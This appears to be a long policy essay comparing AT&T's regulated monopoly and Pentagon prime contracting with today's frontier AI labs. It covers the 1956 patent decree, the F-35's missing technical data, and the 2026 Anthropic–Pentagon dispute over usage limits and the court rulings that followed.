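The decree opened 7,820 patents to royalty-free licensing, about 1.3 percent of all patents in force in the United States. AT&T had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of a product's net sales price. A company that would have paid a 4 percent royalty saved $40,000 on $1 million of equipment sales, and it no longer had to bargain with AT&T for a license.

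Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited the Bell patents. Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, even when the license is free. They compared each Bell patent with others from the same year and technical class that had received the same number of citations before 1949. They used only Bell patents from before the lawsuit, because AT&T could have changed what it patented in response, and found matches for 4,533 of them among 70,180 other patents.

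Citations to the Bell patents and the comparison patents rose and fell together from 1949 to 1954. After that, the Bell patents were cited more until 1960, when the average one expired. Over five years, they received about 17 percent more citations than expected from the comparison, or roughly 1,000 extra. The increase started a year before the decree, which is consistent with AT&T having already offered to license its patents in 1954.

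Young and small companies and individual inventors produced more than two-thirds of the gain. Their follow-on inventions rose by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for large, established companies. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) roughly estimates that the additional patents were worth up to $5.8 billion.

None of the increase appeared in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. The published version of the study, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), likewise found a lasting gain only in other markets. About 58 percent of the patents were used mainly in fields such as electronics and machinery, where AT&T did not compete. A small company could turn one of those patents into a product and sell it to anyone. But a company that used a free patent to make a better telephone still had to sell it to AT&T's operating companies,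 which bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else.

Citations are an imperfect measure, since patent examiners add some of them and many inventions never become products. But the close match before 1955 makes a general boom in electronics an unlikely explanation for the result.

Bell Labs' knowledge also spread for reasons other than the decree. AT&T began licensing the transistor in 1952 and held symposia to teach other companies how to make it. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that use of the technology then spread dramatically, four years before the decree. AT&T was under threat of a breakup at the time, so its decision to share the technology was not entirely voluntary. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the 1949 suit with letting the commercial semiconductor industry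 get started. He also pointed to scientists who took their skills from Bell Labs to other companies.

### Slow adoption and blocked rivals

Critics of the monopoly argue that AT&T invented far more than it used. An FCC investigation in the 1930s found that the company owned or controlled 9,255 patents but was actively using only 4,225 of them. Some important ideas were also slow to reach customers. AT&T opened its first large commercial electronic exchange in 1965, 18 years after the invention of the transistor, and Americans could not buy cellular service until 1983, although Bell Labs had described the idea in 1947. The FCC shares the blame for the cellular delay because it was slow to make radio frequencies available. But AT&T lost little by waiting because its customers were captive, and replacing equipment early would have meant scrapping what those customers were still paying for.

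AT&T also used its control of the network to keep other companies' products off it. It fought for decades against customers who attached their own equipment, until the FCC ruled against it in the Carterfone case of 1968. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee, says that decision helped create the conditions for the answering machine, the fax machine and the modem (Ramzanali, 2026).

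Regulators found these practices hard to judge because AT&T held most of the relevant information. A state commission could ask whether a local company paid too much for switches, but it had little competitive market to check the price against. It also had to decide how much of a national laboratory's cost local customers should pay. AT&T's headquarters had about 3,000 staff, including lawyers and accountants who helped the operating companies with rate cases across the country. The 1956 decree required Western Electric to keep accounts that provided a valid basis for calculating its costs, but regulators still depended on the company to produce them.

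AT&T's defenders replied that one organization could make millions of telephones and thousands of exchanges work together better than rival manufacturers could. Western Electric also argued that it won its business on merit, since its contracts did not oblige the operating companies to buy from it. The fall in its share of their purchases after the breakup counts against that second claim. In 1982 AT&T's companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric. By 1986, when the local companies were independent, the share had fallen to 58 percent.

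The stronger defense of the monopoly is that few companies facing competition would have paid for so much research with such uncertain uses. Bell Labs produced the transistor, information theory, the solar cell and the Unix operating system. Evidence that smaller companies made good use of the transistor does not mean that they would have invented it.

### The laboratory after the breakup

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, this time over AT&T's treatment of rival equipment makers and long-distance companies. The Pentagon again pressed for a settlement, but William Baxter, who ran the antitrust division under President Reagan, refused to back down. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local operating companies, which became seven independent regional companies on January 1, 1984. AT&T kept Western Electric and most of Bell Labs but lost the companies whose payments had supported the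 research.

Many people feared that the breakup would harm Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate that patenting by AT&T and the other successor companies fell by about 107 patents a year, or 24 percent, though their number of top inventions did not fall. Other companies more than made up the difference. Telecommunications patents by US inventors rose by 19 percent relative to similar fields, or about 1,065 a year, and the industry's research spending also rose. Ending AT&T's control over access to customers thus increased innovation in telecommunications, which free access to its patents alone had not done.

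These estimates end in 1990, so they may miss a slower decline in basic research. In 1996, AT&T put most of the laboratory into a separate equipment company, Lucent, and the laboratory later passed to Nokia. A laboratory that depends on equipment sales has to justify long projects in a way that Bell Labs in 1950 did not.

### Proposals to treat AI as a utility

Several writers have recently proposed applying parts of the AT&T bargain to AI. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025) called for utility regulation on grounds of safety and livelihoods. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has predicted that intelligence will become "a utility like electricity or water," although this does not necessarily mean he wants a regulator to set the price.

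Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, explains that lawmakers never had a strict test for what counts as a utility. Utilities tend to provide services that many other activities depend on, in markets where something weakens competition, such as the high cost of switching suppliers. In some industries, many activities plainly depend on AI models. Whether competition is weakened is more doubtful while several labs offer similar models, though a business that has built its software around one model may find it expensive to switch.

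The label covers several kinds of rule. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) discuss equal treatment of customers, price regulation, requirements that systems work together, and structural separation, which would keep a company from owning businesses at different levels of the AI industry. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* instead proposes utility rules for the cloud companies that rent out computing power, and compares these companies with the railroads that once gave secret discounts to favored shippers.

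Ramzanali asked senators to consider a narrower rule barring AI companies from unreasonably discriminating among similar customers in price, speed or quality. He cited Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool ran partly on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic, which was selling a competing tool called Claude Code, restricted Windsurf's access after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy the startup. A company may have ordinary reasons not to supply a rival's future subsidiary, but the case shows how much a startup can lose when, like AT&T's equipment rivals, it depends on a supplier that is also a competitor.

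Ramzanali's rule would cover every model provider from the start. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes waiting for evidence and imposing duties only on a provider that meets four conditions: other businesses depend on it, it competes with them, it has discriminated against them, and they would find it hard to switch. By its assessment in April 2026, Google and OpenAI met all four, while Anthropic's consumer service met only one. Providers would have to keep records that auditors could use to compare the service different customers receive. A companion paper of the same name acknowledges that US courts are reluctant to impose broad duties to deal with competitors, so new legislation would probably be necessary.

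Full price regulation would be harder to transfer to AI. Knowledge Problem observes that the utility system works tolerably well when demand grows steadily and predictably, which demand for AI does not. A commission had time to value a telephone exchange and spread its cost over many bills because the exchange could serve for decades, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within a year. Regulators would also have to rely largely on the labs to learn which training costs were reasonable. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*, the former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler stresses the importance of an expert agency. Such an agency might reduce that dependence if it could hire people who understand the technology.

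### Bell Labs and the frontier labs

| Question | Bell Labs under AT&T | Frontier labs today |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Telephone users; the government for military work | Investors and customers, at unregulated prices |
| Who owns plant and product? | AT&T, though others could license its patents; the government owned Sandia | Labs and their suppliers, with no compulsory licensing |
| Who decides what is built? | AT&T, within the businesses the decree allowed | Labs |
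| Who decides how it is used? | AT&T, under rules that regulators could overturn | Labs, through their terms of use |
| Who bears losses? | Telephone users, if regulators accepted the costs; otherwise shareholders | Mainly investors, lenders and suppliers |
| Who may inspect? | The FCC, state commissions and the Justice Department | NIST, by agreement with some labs |
| Who can leave or be replaced? | Most customers had no alternative; AT&T left Sandia | Customers can change labs; labs can stop serving the government |

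AT&T accepted regulation partly because it received a protected monopoly in return. Frontier labs have no protected market and no duty to serve, so the government cannot offer to preserve a monopoly in exchange for lower prices or open patents. It can offer land, permits and contracts, but a lab can turn those down and keep selling to the public. Giving one lab a protected market would give the government that bargaining power, but it would remove the competition that now lets the Pentagon change suppliers.

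The results of the 1956 decree also bear on proposals to open up AI technology. If the government made labs license their models cheaply, small companies would probably benefit most in fields where the labs sell no products. In coding tools or office software, a startup with the right to use a model might still struggle to reach customers through a rival's platform. Rules on equal treatment address that problem more directly than free licenses do.

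The Pentagon's role in the 1949 antitrust case is a warning for future AI regulators. While the Justice Department was trying to break up AT&T, the company was designing the Army's missiles and running a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Pentagon, which depended on the company, argued AT&T's case inside the government. It has less reason to protect any one AI lab as long as several can do the same work.

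## How does the Pentagon control its prime contractors?

Lockheed Martin belongs to private shareholders, but it builds to military requirements for a market with one dominant buyer, which economists call a monopsony. It needs the Pentagon's orders to develop a stealth fighter and the government's permission to export it, and it cannot sell one to the public. AT&T, by contrast, sold telephone service to the whole country, and the Pentagon was one of millions of customers, though an influential one. As the dominant buyer of weapons, the Pentagon can often dictate terms before it signs the main contract, but much less often afterward.

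### Controls over the life of a weapon

The Pentagon's control starts with the requirement, a document in which the armed services state what a weapon must do, such as how far it must fly and what it must carry. Until 2025 a Pentagon-wide process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, reviewed requirements before a program could start. Technology companies disliked its detailed demands, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished it, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* recounts. After the requirement is set, a program moves through design, prototypes, testing, production and decades of maintenance. At the main decision points, called milestones, a senior official can approve the next stage, send the program back or stop it.

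The next control is on price. Competition gives companies a reason to keep their bids down, but when only one company can do the work, the Pentagon has to bargain with a seller that knows its own costs far better than the Pentagon does. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, a company negotiating a large contract without competition must hand over its cost data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current.

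Suppose a prime contractor proposes to buy 200 sets of landing gear at $1 million each, although it already holds a supplier's quote for $900,000 each. It has overstated its costs by $20 million. With 10 percent profit on top, the price is $22 million too high, and the government can later take that money back with interest. The act stops the company from negotiating with false or outdated figures, but it does not limit profits or make the company efficient.

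Certified figures are of little use if a company can choose how to count, so the cost accounting standards require it to divide shared costs by a consistent method. A factory might make airliner parts at a fixed price and missiles under a contract that reimburses its costs. If it spends $100 million a year on heating, security and managers, it has a motive to charge as much of that as possible to the missiles. Under the standards, it cannot switch the basis for dividing these costs from labor hours to floor space whenever that would raise the government's bill.

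The Defense Contract Audit Agency checks the books behind these figures. Another Pentagon office, the Defense Contract Management Agency, keeps staff at major factories who inspect the work and can reject defective products.

Finally, the Pentagon can end a contract. It can terminate "for convenience" without alleging fault. It then pays for the work done and a reasonable profit on it, but not the profit the company expected on the rest. If the company has failed to perform, the Pentagon can terminate for default and may recover the extra cost of buying elsewhere. Terminating for default is slow and risky when the contract is for a major weapon. The Navy terminated its A-12 attack aircraft contract for default in 1991, and the dispute with the two contractors lasted until a settlement in 2014.

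### What commercial purchases and other transactions leave out

In the 1990s Congress removed several of these controls for commercial products, on the theory that market competition already limits their prices. According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the reforms exempted commercial purchases from both certified cost data requirements and the cost accounting standards. Commercial items made up 30 to 50 percent of Pentagon procurements in the early 2000s and have made up more than 88 percent of new awards since 2011. The 88 percent figure appears to count awards rather than dollars, so it overstates the share of the budget exempt from the controls.

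The exemption makes sense for a laptop, since the Pentagon can see what other buyers pay for it, but less sense for a product that counts as commercial and has few other buyers.

Other transaction agreements are exempt from still more of the rules, including the Competition in Contracting Act and the Contract Disputes Act, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A company whose prototype succeeds can also move into production without competing again. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, encouraged the use of these agreements in some cases. He also warned of corruption, and of badly written agreements that make it "very hard to hold the contractor accountable for their performance."

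| Control | Negotiated weapon contract | Commercial purchase | Other transaction agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The Pentagon writes them | The seller offers what it already makes | The two sides agree on a prototype |
| Certified cost data | Mandatory on large contracts without competition | Exempt | Exempt, unless negotiated |
| Cost accounting standards | Apply to larger contracts | Exempt | Exempt, unless negotiated |
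| Audits | Broad access to cost records | Little access | Depends on the agreement |
| Inspection | In the factory, during production | Mainly of the finished product | Depends on the agreement |
| Termination | For convenience or default | For convenience or default | Depends on the agreement |

The AI labs have sold to the Pentagon mainly through the two kinds of deal with the fewest controls. Their subscriptions are commercial products, and the July 2025 awards were other transaction agreements (Anthropic described its own as a two-year prototype deal). Neither kind of deal automatically lets an auditor find out what a model cost to train.

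### From 51 companies to five

In 1993 William Perry, then the deputy defense secretary, invited about two dozen defense executives to dinner at the Pentagon. The Cold War was over, and he told them to plan for a lasting drop in military spending. Norman Augustine, the head of Martin Marietta, named the evening the Last Supper. According to *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, an essay on Dubach's personal blog, the message was that the budget could support roughly one prime contractor for each type of equipment and that the government would not prevent mergers.

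Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The Department of Defense confirms the figure that critics of these mergers usually cite, a fall from 51 aerospace and defense prime contractors to five during the 1990s. The survivors were Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Raytheon, now called RTX. Its counts for particular weapons say more about the choice a buyer has:

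| Weapon | US contractors in 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The Pentagon had eight companies that could build a fighter, not 51, and it let that number fall to three, partly by choice. But it did not approve every merger. The Pentagon reviews defense mergers and advises the antitrust agencies, and in 1998 Lockheed gave up its plan to buy Northrop Grumman after the Justice Department sued to block the deal.

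The Department of Defense conceded that studies had found no strong link between supplier consolidation and program costs. It worried more about fragile supplies and about companies having less reason to innovate or perform well. Over the ten years to 2021, the Pentagon awarded about 54 percent of its contract dollars through competition, but for major weapons and equipment the share has historically been between 15 and 40 percent. Many of the contracts awarded without competition extend ones that a company originally won against rivals, because by then bringing in a second manufacturer would cost too much.

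### The F-35 and its missing data

Lockheed beat Boeing in 2001 for the right to build the F-35, a stealth fighter with versions for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. The program is now the Pentagon's most expensive, with an estimated total cost of $2.1 trillion, according to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD’s Largest Weapons Program* (2025). GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) estimates that operating and repairing the American fleet until 2088 will cost $1.6 trillion, roughly three-quarters of that total. The government therefore had two competing bidders when it had spent almost none of the money, and most of the money will go to maintaining jets that only their makers fully understand.

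F-35s are often unfit to fly. Between fiscal 2021 and 2025, the share of time that a jet could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67 to 44 percent, and the share of time that it could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent. In a fleet of just over 800, about 200 aircraft are fully capable on an average day.

A major reason is that the Pentagon lacks much of the technical data for the aircraft, meaning the drawings, software and repair instructions that a mechanic needs. For example, military maintainers told GAO in 2025 that they could not repair significant corrosion without the contractor's help because they lacked the data. The F-35 program office has planned projects to improve maintenance and then never started them, often because the data cost too much or negotiations with the vendor dragged on. GAO warned about this in 2014 and recommended a long-term plan for acquiring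 the data. The Pentagon agreed but still has not fully carried out the recommendation.

A government can pay for a weapon's development and still be unable to repair it. The Department of Defense describes several ways this happens in weapons programs generally. Data rights depend on who paid for development, and this rule applies separately to each part, down to the smallest practical component. Some research that the government reimburses also counts as the company's own spending. A mostly publicly funded design can therefore contain a few components that count as privately funded. If the Pentagon wants another company to maintain the system, it has to remove the data on those components from the package, which leaves what procurement officials call "Swiss cheese" data rights and gives bidders little they can use. The Pentagon may also be unable to use data it has rights to, because no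 contract required the company to deliver them.

The Air Force owns the plant in Fort Worth, Texas, where Lockheed assembles the F-35. It could replace Lockheed with another company there, but the new operator would lack much of the information it needed. At Hanford, General Electric could take over from DuPont because the Army owned the patents and drawings as well as the reactors.

Lockheed's bargaining power also shows up in the bonuses that the Pentagon pays it. Between 2020 and 2023, the program office offered incentive fees for keeping the jets ready and supplying spare parts. The contract allowed the two sides to adjust Lockheed's score for delays that were not its fault, such as late maintenance by the military. GAO estimated the effect:

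| Incentive, 2020–2023 | Fee on the unadjusted score | Fee paid |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft able to perform all missions | $30 million | More than $55 million |
| Supply of spare parts | $30 million | More than $59 million |

GAO found that the adjustments seemed to follow the contract, but the contract's targets were well below what the armed services said they needed. Program officials said this was because Lockheed had "a lot of leverage in negotiations." In 2024 they set the target for one measure of parts supply at 77 percent, down from 82 percent the year before, partly to keep the company engaged in talks on the next contract. GAO found in 2025 that Lockheed could also earn part of its fee for on-time delivery when a jet was up to 60 days late. All 110 jets it delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days.

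The program office also struggled to use the controls it had. Audit rights depend on capable staff and good records, but the office gave GAO three versions of the spreadsheet behind its fee payments and could not always explain the differences. The government owns the F-35's spare parts until they are installed, but it has no record of how many it has bought or where they all are, and relies heavily on the contractors' information.

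The government is partly to blame. The program office concluded that the government had spent too little on parts and repair depots because it preferred to buy more aircraft. The office now wants an extra $13.7 billion through fiscal 2031. Better data would not supply missing parts such as canopies, and some of the factories that make scarce parts are already at capacity. But if the Pentagon held the data, it could ask other companies to bid for more of the repairs. At present it can threaten to buy fewer new jets, but it needs Lockheed to keep the existing ones flying.

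### Who needs whose money

Lockheed depends heavily on the Pentagon. Its 2024 annual report attributed 73 percent of its $71 billion in sales, or about $52 billion, to the US government. Dubach puts government contracts at 92.5 percent of sales, which is too high for the US government alone because Lockheed also supplies allied governments.

No equally complete figure exists for the labs, but reports and court filings allow rough estimates. For OpenAI, the table counts the full $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon award as one year's sales, which is generous, but leaves out its other government business. *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, from the research firm TBR, makes the same calculation and gets 0.8 percent of a rumored $25 billion in annual revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $40 billion by July 2026, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*, a market-research profile.

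Anthropic's government figure is a forecast from before the Pentagon excluded the company in early 2026. Its executives told a court that they had expected more than $500 million a year in recurring public-sector revenue, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. The total revenue figure is four times the $17 billion that Anthropic took in during the third quarter, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

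| Company | Government sales | Annual revenue | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin, 2024 | $52 billion | $71 billion | 73% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | $0.2 billion | $40 billion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $0.5 billion | $68 billion | 0.7% |

Dubach gives higher shares for the labs, 5 percent for OpenAI and 2 percent for Anthropic, without explaining where they come from. Some of the gap may come from timing, because the government's share of Anthropic's revenue shrank as the company's other business grew quickly. In February 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, the same $500 million would have been 3.6 percent. On any of these estimates, Lockheed depends on government money at least ten times as heavily as either lab.

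A buyer's usual threat is to stop buying, so it has less leverage over a company when it provides only a small share of that company's revenue. The F-35 accounts for about 26 percent of Lockheed's sales. Losing half of that would cut the company's revenue by about 13 percent, and Lockheed could not easily use a fighter assembly line for other work. Anthropic took in $500 million about every three days in the third quarter. It could replace a year of lost public-sector revenue within a week by using the same computers to serve other customers.

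The Pentagon's share of a company's sales also affects whether it can impose the earlier controls. Lockheed provides certified cost data and accepts resident inspectors because it has no comparable market without them. An AI lab can decline such terms and sell to banks instead, and it won't design its main model around a customer that accounts for 1 percent of its sales. Lauren Dailey, who helped the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office adopt other transaction agreements, said that in a place like Silicon Valley the department was "not even an important minority buyer." The department's officers had to change how they bought before technology companies would deal with them.

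The government's influence on a lab does extend beyond what it spends. After the exclusion, one financial-technology customer cut a planned $10 million Anthropic contract to $5 million, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share prospectus still warned in October that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled. Threatening a supplier's reputation might punish a refusal, but it is a clumsy way to manage the supplier because it gives officials no way to adjust a design, check a cost or correct a late delivery.

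Dubach expects the labs to become more like Lockheed as military budgets for AI grow. Classified work requires cleared staff and separate facilities, and a company that has paid for them will want to keep using them. He points to Palantir, a data-analysis company that gets 53.7 percent of its revenue from governments. The argument fits Palantir better than the frontier labs. The Pentagon's request for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 was $13.4 billion, less than Anthropic took in during one quarter.

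### The latest stage of a long privatization?

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, an October 2026 essay by Toh and Mullins, places the Pentagon's dependence on AI companies in a longer history. During the Second World War, government planners set prices, allocated scarce materials and dictated the terms on which industry made weapons. By the end of the 1970s, the government was handing more technology development to companies, and over the next two decades it also gave up much of its own capacity to build and maintain weapons and to manage their purchase. Officials expected competition to deliver better technology at lower cost, but the industry consolidated and costs did not fall. Toh and Mullins think the Pentagon is repeating that mistake by renting AI that it can neither fully inspect nor control.

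Their best example is the Maven Smart System, software that helps officers find and select targets. Taxpayers funded its development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. This is close to the F-35 problem, except that instead of drawings, the Pentagon is missing the software and the data that flow through it. Models from several labs run inside the system, so the Pentagon might replace one model and still depend just as much on Palantir.

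Toh and Mullins accept that buying commercial technology can save money and free the government to concentrate on military work, and they do not want the Pentagon to stop. But they want the government to rebuild enough expertise to develop, maintain and oversee important parts of its AI systems, starting with the data, and to accept that this will be slower and more expensive at first. The Bell Report proposed much the same remedy for research contracting in 1962.

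The F-35 complicates their account because the Pentagon did more than rent a commercial product. It set the aircraft's requirements, paid for its development and had the right to audit its maker, yet it still lost much of its bargaining power. The most harm came from committing to one supplier for decades without getting the data it needed to switch. An AI model bought under much weaker rules could leave the Pentagon less dependent on its supplier if several labs offer something similar and the Pentagon can switch within months.

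Supporters of commercial buying have good arguments about money and speed. The Pentagon's Silicon Valley office aimed to sign contracts in months rather than years. By the time the office became permanent, it had awarded 104 contracts worth $354 million. Weapons programs that spend a decade in development cannot keep up with models that improve every few months. Hegseth defended his looser purchasing rules by saying he meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

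A commercial supplier also spreads its costs over all its customers. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 90 times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement. The Pentagon could not have built a comparable model for what it agreed to pay. Competition can lower prices without any effort by the Pentagon's negotiators. Anthropic told investors that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Meanwhile, the program office's estimates of the yearly cost of maintaining each Air Force F-35 rose by 12 percent over two years, partly because the service planned to fly more.

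These savings depend on the labs continuing to compete. They also cover only the price of the model, not the cost of switching to another. Toh and Mullins cite reports that the Pentagon was still struggling to remove Anthropic's models from important systems months after ordering them out.

### Prime contractors and frontier labs

| Question | Prime contractors | Frontier labs selling to the Pentagon |
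|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The Pentagon, for development and production | Investors and other customers pay for the models; the Pentagon pays for access and prototypes |
| Who owns plant and product? | Companies own most plants; the Pentagon owns the weapons but often lacks the data | Labs and their suppliers |
| Who decides what is built? | The Pentagon, through its requirements | Labs; the Pentagon shapes the prototypes |
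| Who decides how it is used? | The Pentagon | Both sides, by negotiation |
| Who bears losses? | The Pentagon on cost-type contracts; companies on fixed-price ones | Labs, if costs exceed the fixed payment |
| Who may inspect? | Pentagon auditors and factory inspectors | Whoever the agreement allows |
| Who can leave or be replaced? | The Pentagon often has no other supplier; companies have few other buyers | The Pentagon can change labs; labs have many other customers |

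Lockheed and the Pentagon cannot easily stop doing business with each other, which gives both a reason to settle their disputes. An AI lab and the Pentagon can end their relationship more easily, so officials cannot count on a lab to accept the obligations that Lockheed does.

The Pentagon's advice on weapons would suit AI contracts well. It recommends negotiating for data and licenses while several companies are still competing for the first contract. Where a component has to remain private, it recommends treating that component as a "black box" with published interfaces to the rest of the system, so that another company's version can replace it. A frontier model is an obvious candidate for this treatment. The Pentagon would need to own its data, its tests and the software around the model, but not the model itself. It would also need to check periodically that a rival's model worked in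 the system.

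## Who decides when the government and an AI lab disagree?

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on the military use of its Claude models, and Anthropic refused. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. The government shut Anthropic out of military contracts and forced its products off the market for more than two weeks, but it did not get Claude on the terms it had asked for.

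### The two limits

Anthropic had restricted national security agencies' use of Claude for about two years before anyone at the Pentagon called the restrictions a danger. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, sets out this largely undisputed history. Agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, the usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks a target without a human decision. While those limits were in force, Pentagon security officials vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a top secret clearance.

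The disagreement began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand a general policy, instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

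Anthropic had different reasons for objecting to autonomous warfare and to surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably. That objection could fade as models improve. Anthropic objected to surveillance because it thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing statutes did not anticipate. If an agency lawfully held millions of scattered records about Americans, its analysts could never read them all, but a model could assemble them into a profile of every person, and a promise to stay within the law would not prevent that.

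Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier on national-security grounds. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its usage limits. That 1950 law lets the president require companies to put national defense orders ahead of other work.

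The two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that it was essential. Lin later counted this as evidence that officials did not really expect sabotage.

Hegseth never carried out the second threat, so the dispute did not test how far the Defense Production Act reaches. An order for the existing Claude Gov, the version for national security users, would have been the easier case because Anthropic already supplied it. Forcing the company to retrain the model to do things it now declines to do would have been much harder. The government can weigh and test steel from an unwilling mill, but it is difficult to tell whether unwilling engineers have trained a model as well as they could. In 1942 General Groves also needed engineers from a reluctant company, DuPont, and he got them by persuading the company and accepting its terms.

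On February 26 Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred everyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, the ban would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude to answer its civilian customers' emails.

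Officials kept dealing with the company anyway. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. The Intercept also cites a Wall Street Journal report that, despite the ban, US Central Command used Anthropic's models in bombing Iran, including to identify targets.

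### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reportedly completed its own deal for classified networks on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed." The Intercept obtained an amendment to OpenAI's contract that carries the same date. Under the amendment, OpenAI embeds engineers with the military to help government staff install and use its system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings," including the combatant commands, which run military operations. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section.

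The documents released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but the government had not yet released the companies' contracts for classified networks, which may contain one.

OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like the ones it rejected from Anthropic. Whether they are alike depends on the exact wording. A surveillance clause would restrict the Pentagon more than "all lawful uses" does only if it barred some surveillance that the law permits. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, though he was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost the business. Two of the released documents included a provision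 for OpenAI to minimize how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon both said that these were drafts officials had released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision.

The embedded engineers could give OpenAI a much better view of how the military uses its model. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its usage policy. But OpenAI's engineers are there to make the system work, and the unredacted language does not describe any power for them to stop a use they object to.

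### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Lin handled the challenge to the designation under section 3252 of the military procurement code and to Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The other designation was issued under section 4713 of the general procurement code, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to designations under that section go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington.

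Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government's whole justification was contained in a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

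The remaining claim was that officials could no longer trust Anthropic. The memo tied this to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She also ruled that the company should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that it did not fit the statute, Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries.

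*National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) explains that her order canceled the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, and the orders that nine agencies had issued to carry out Trump's announcement. The order did not require anyone to buy Claude, and the Pentagon could still choose another provider by lawful means.

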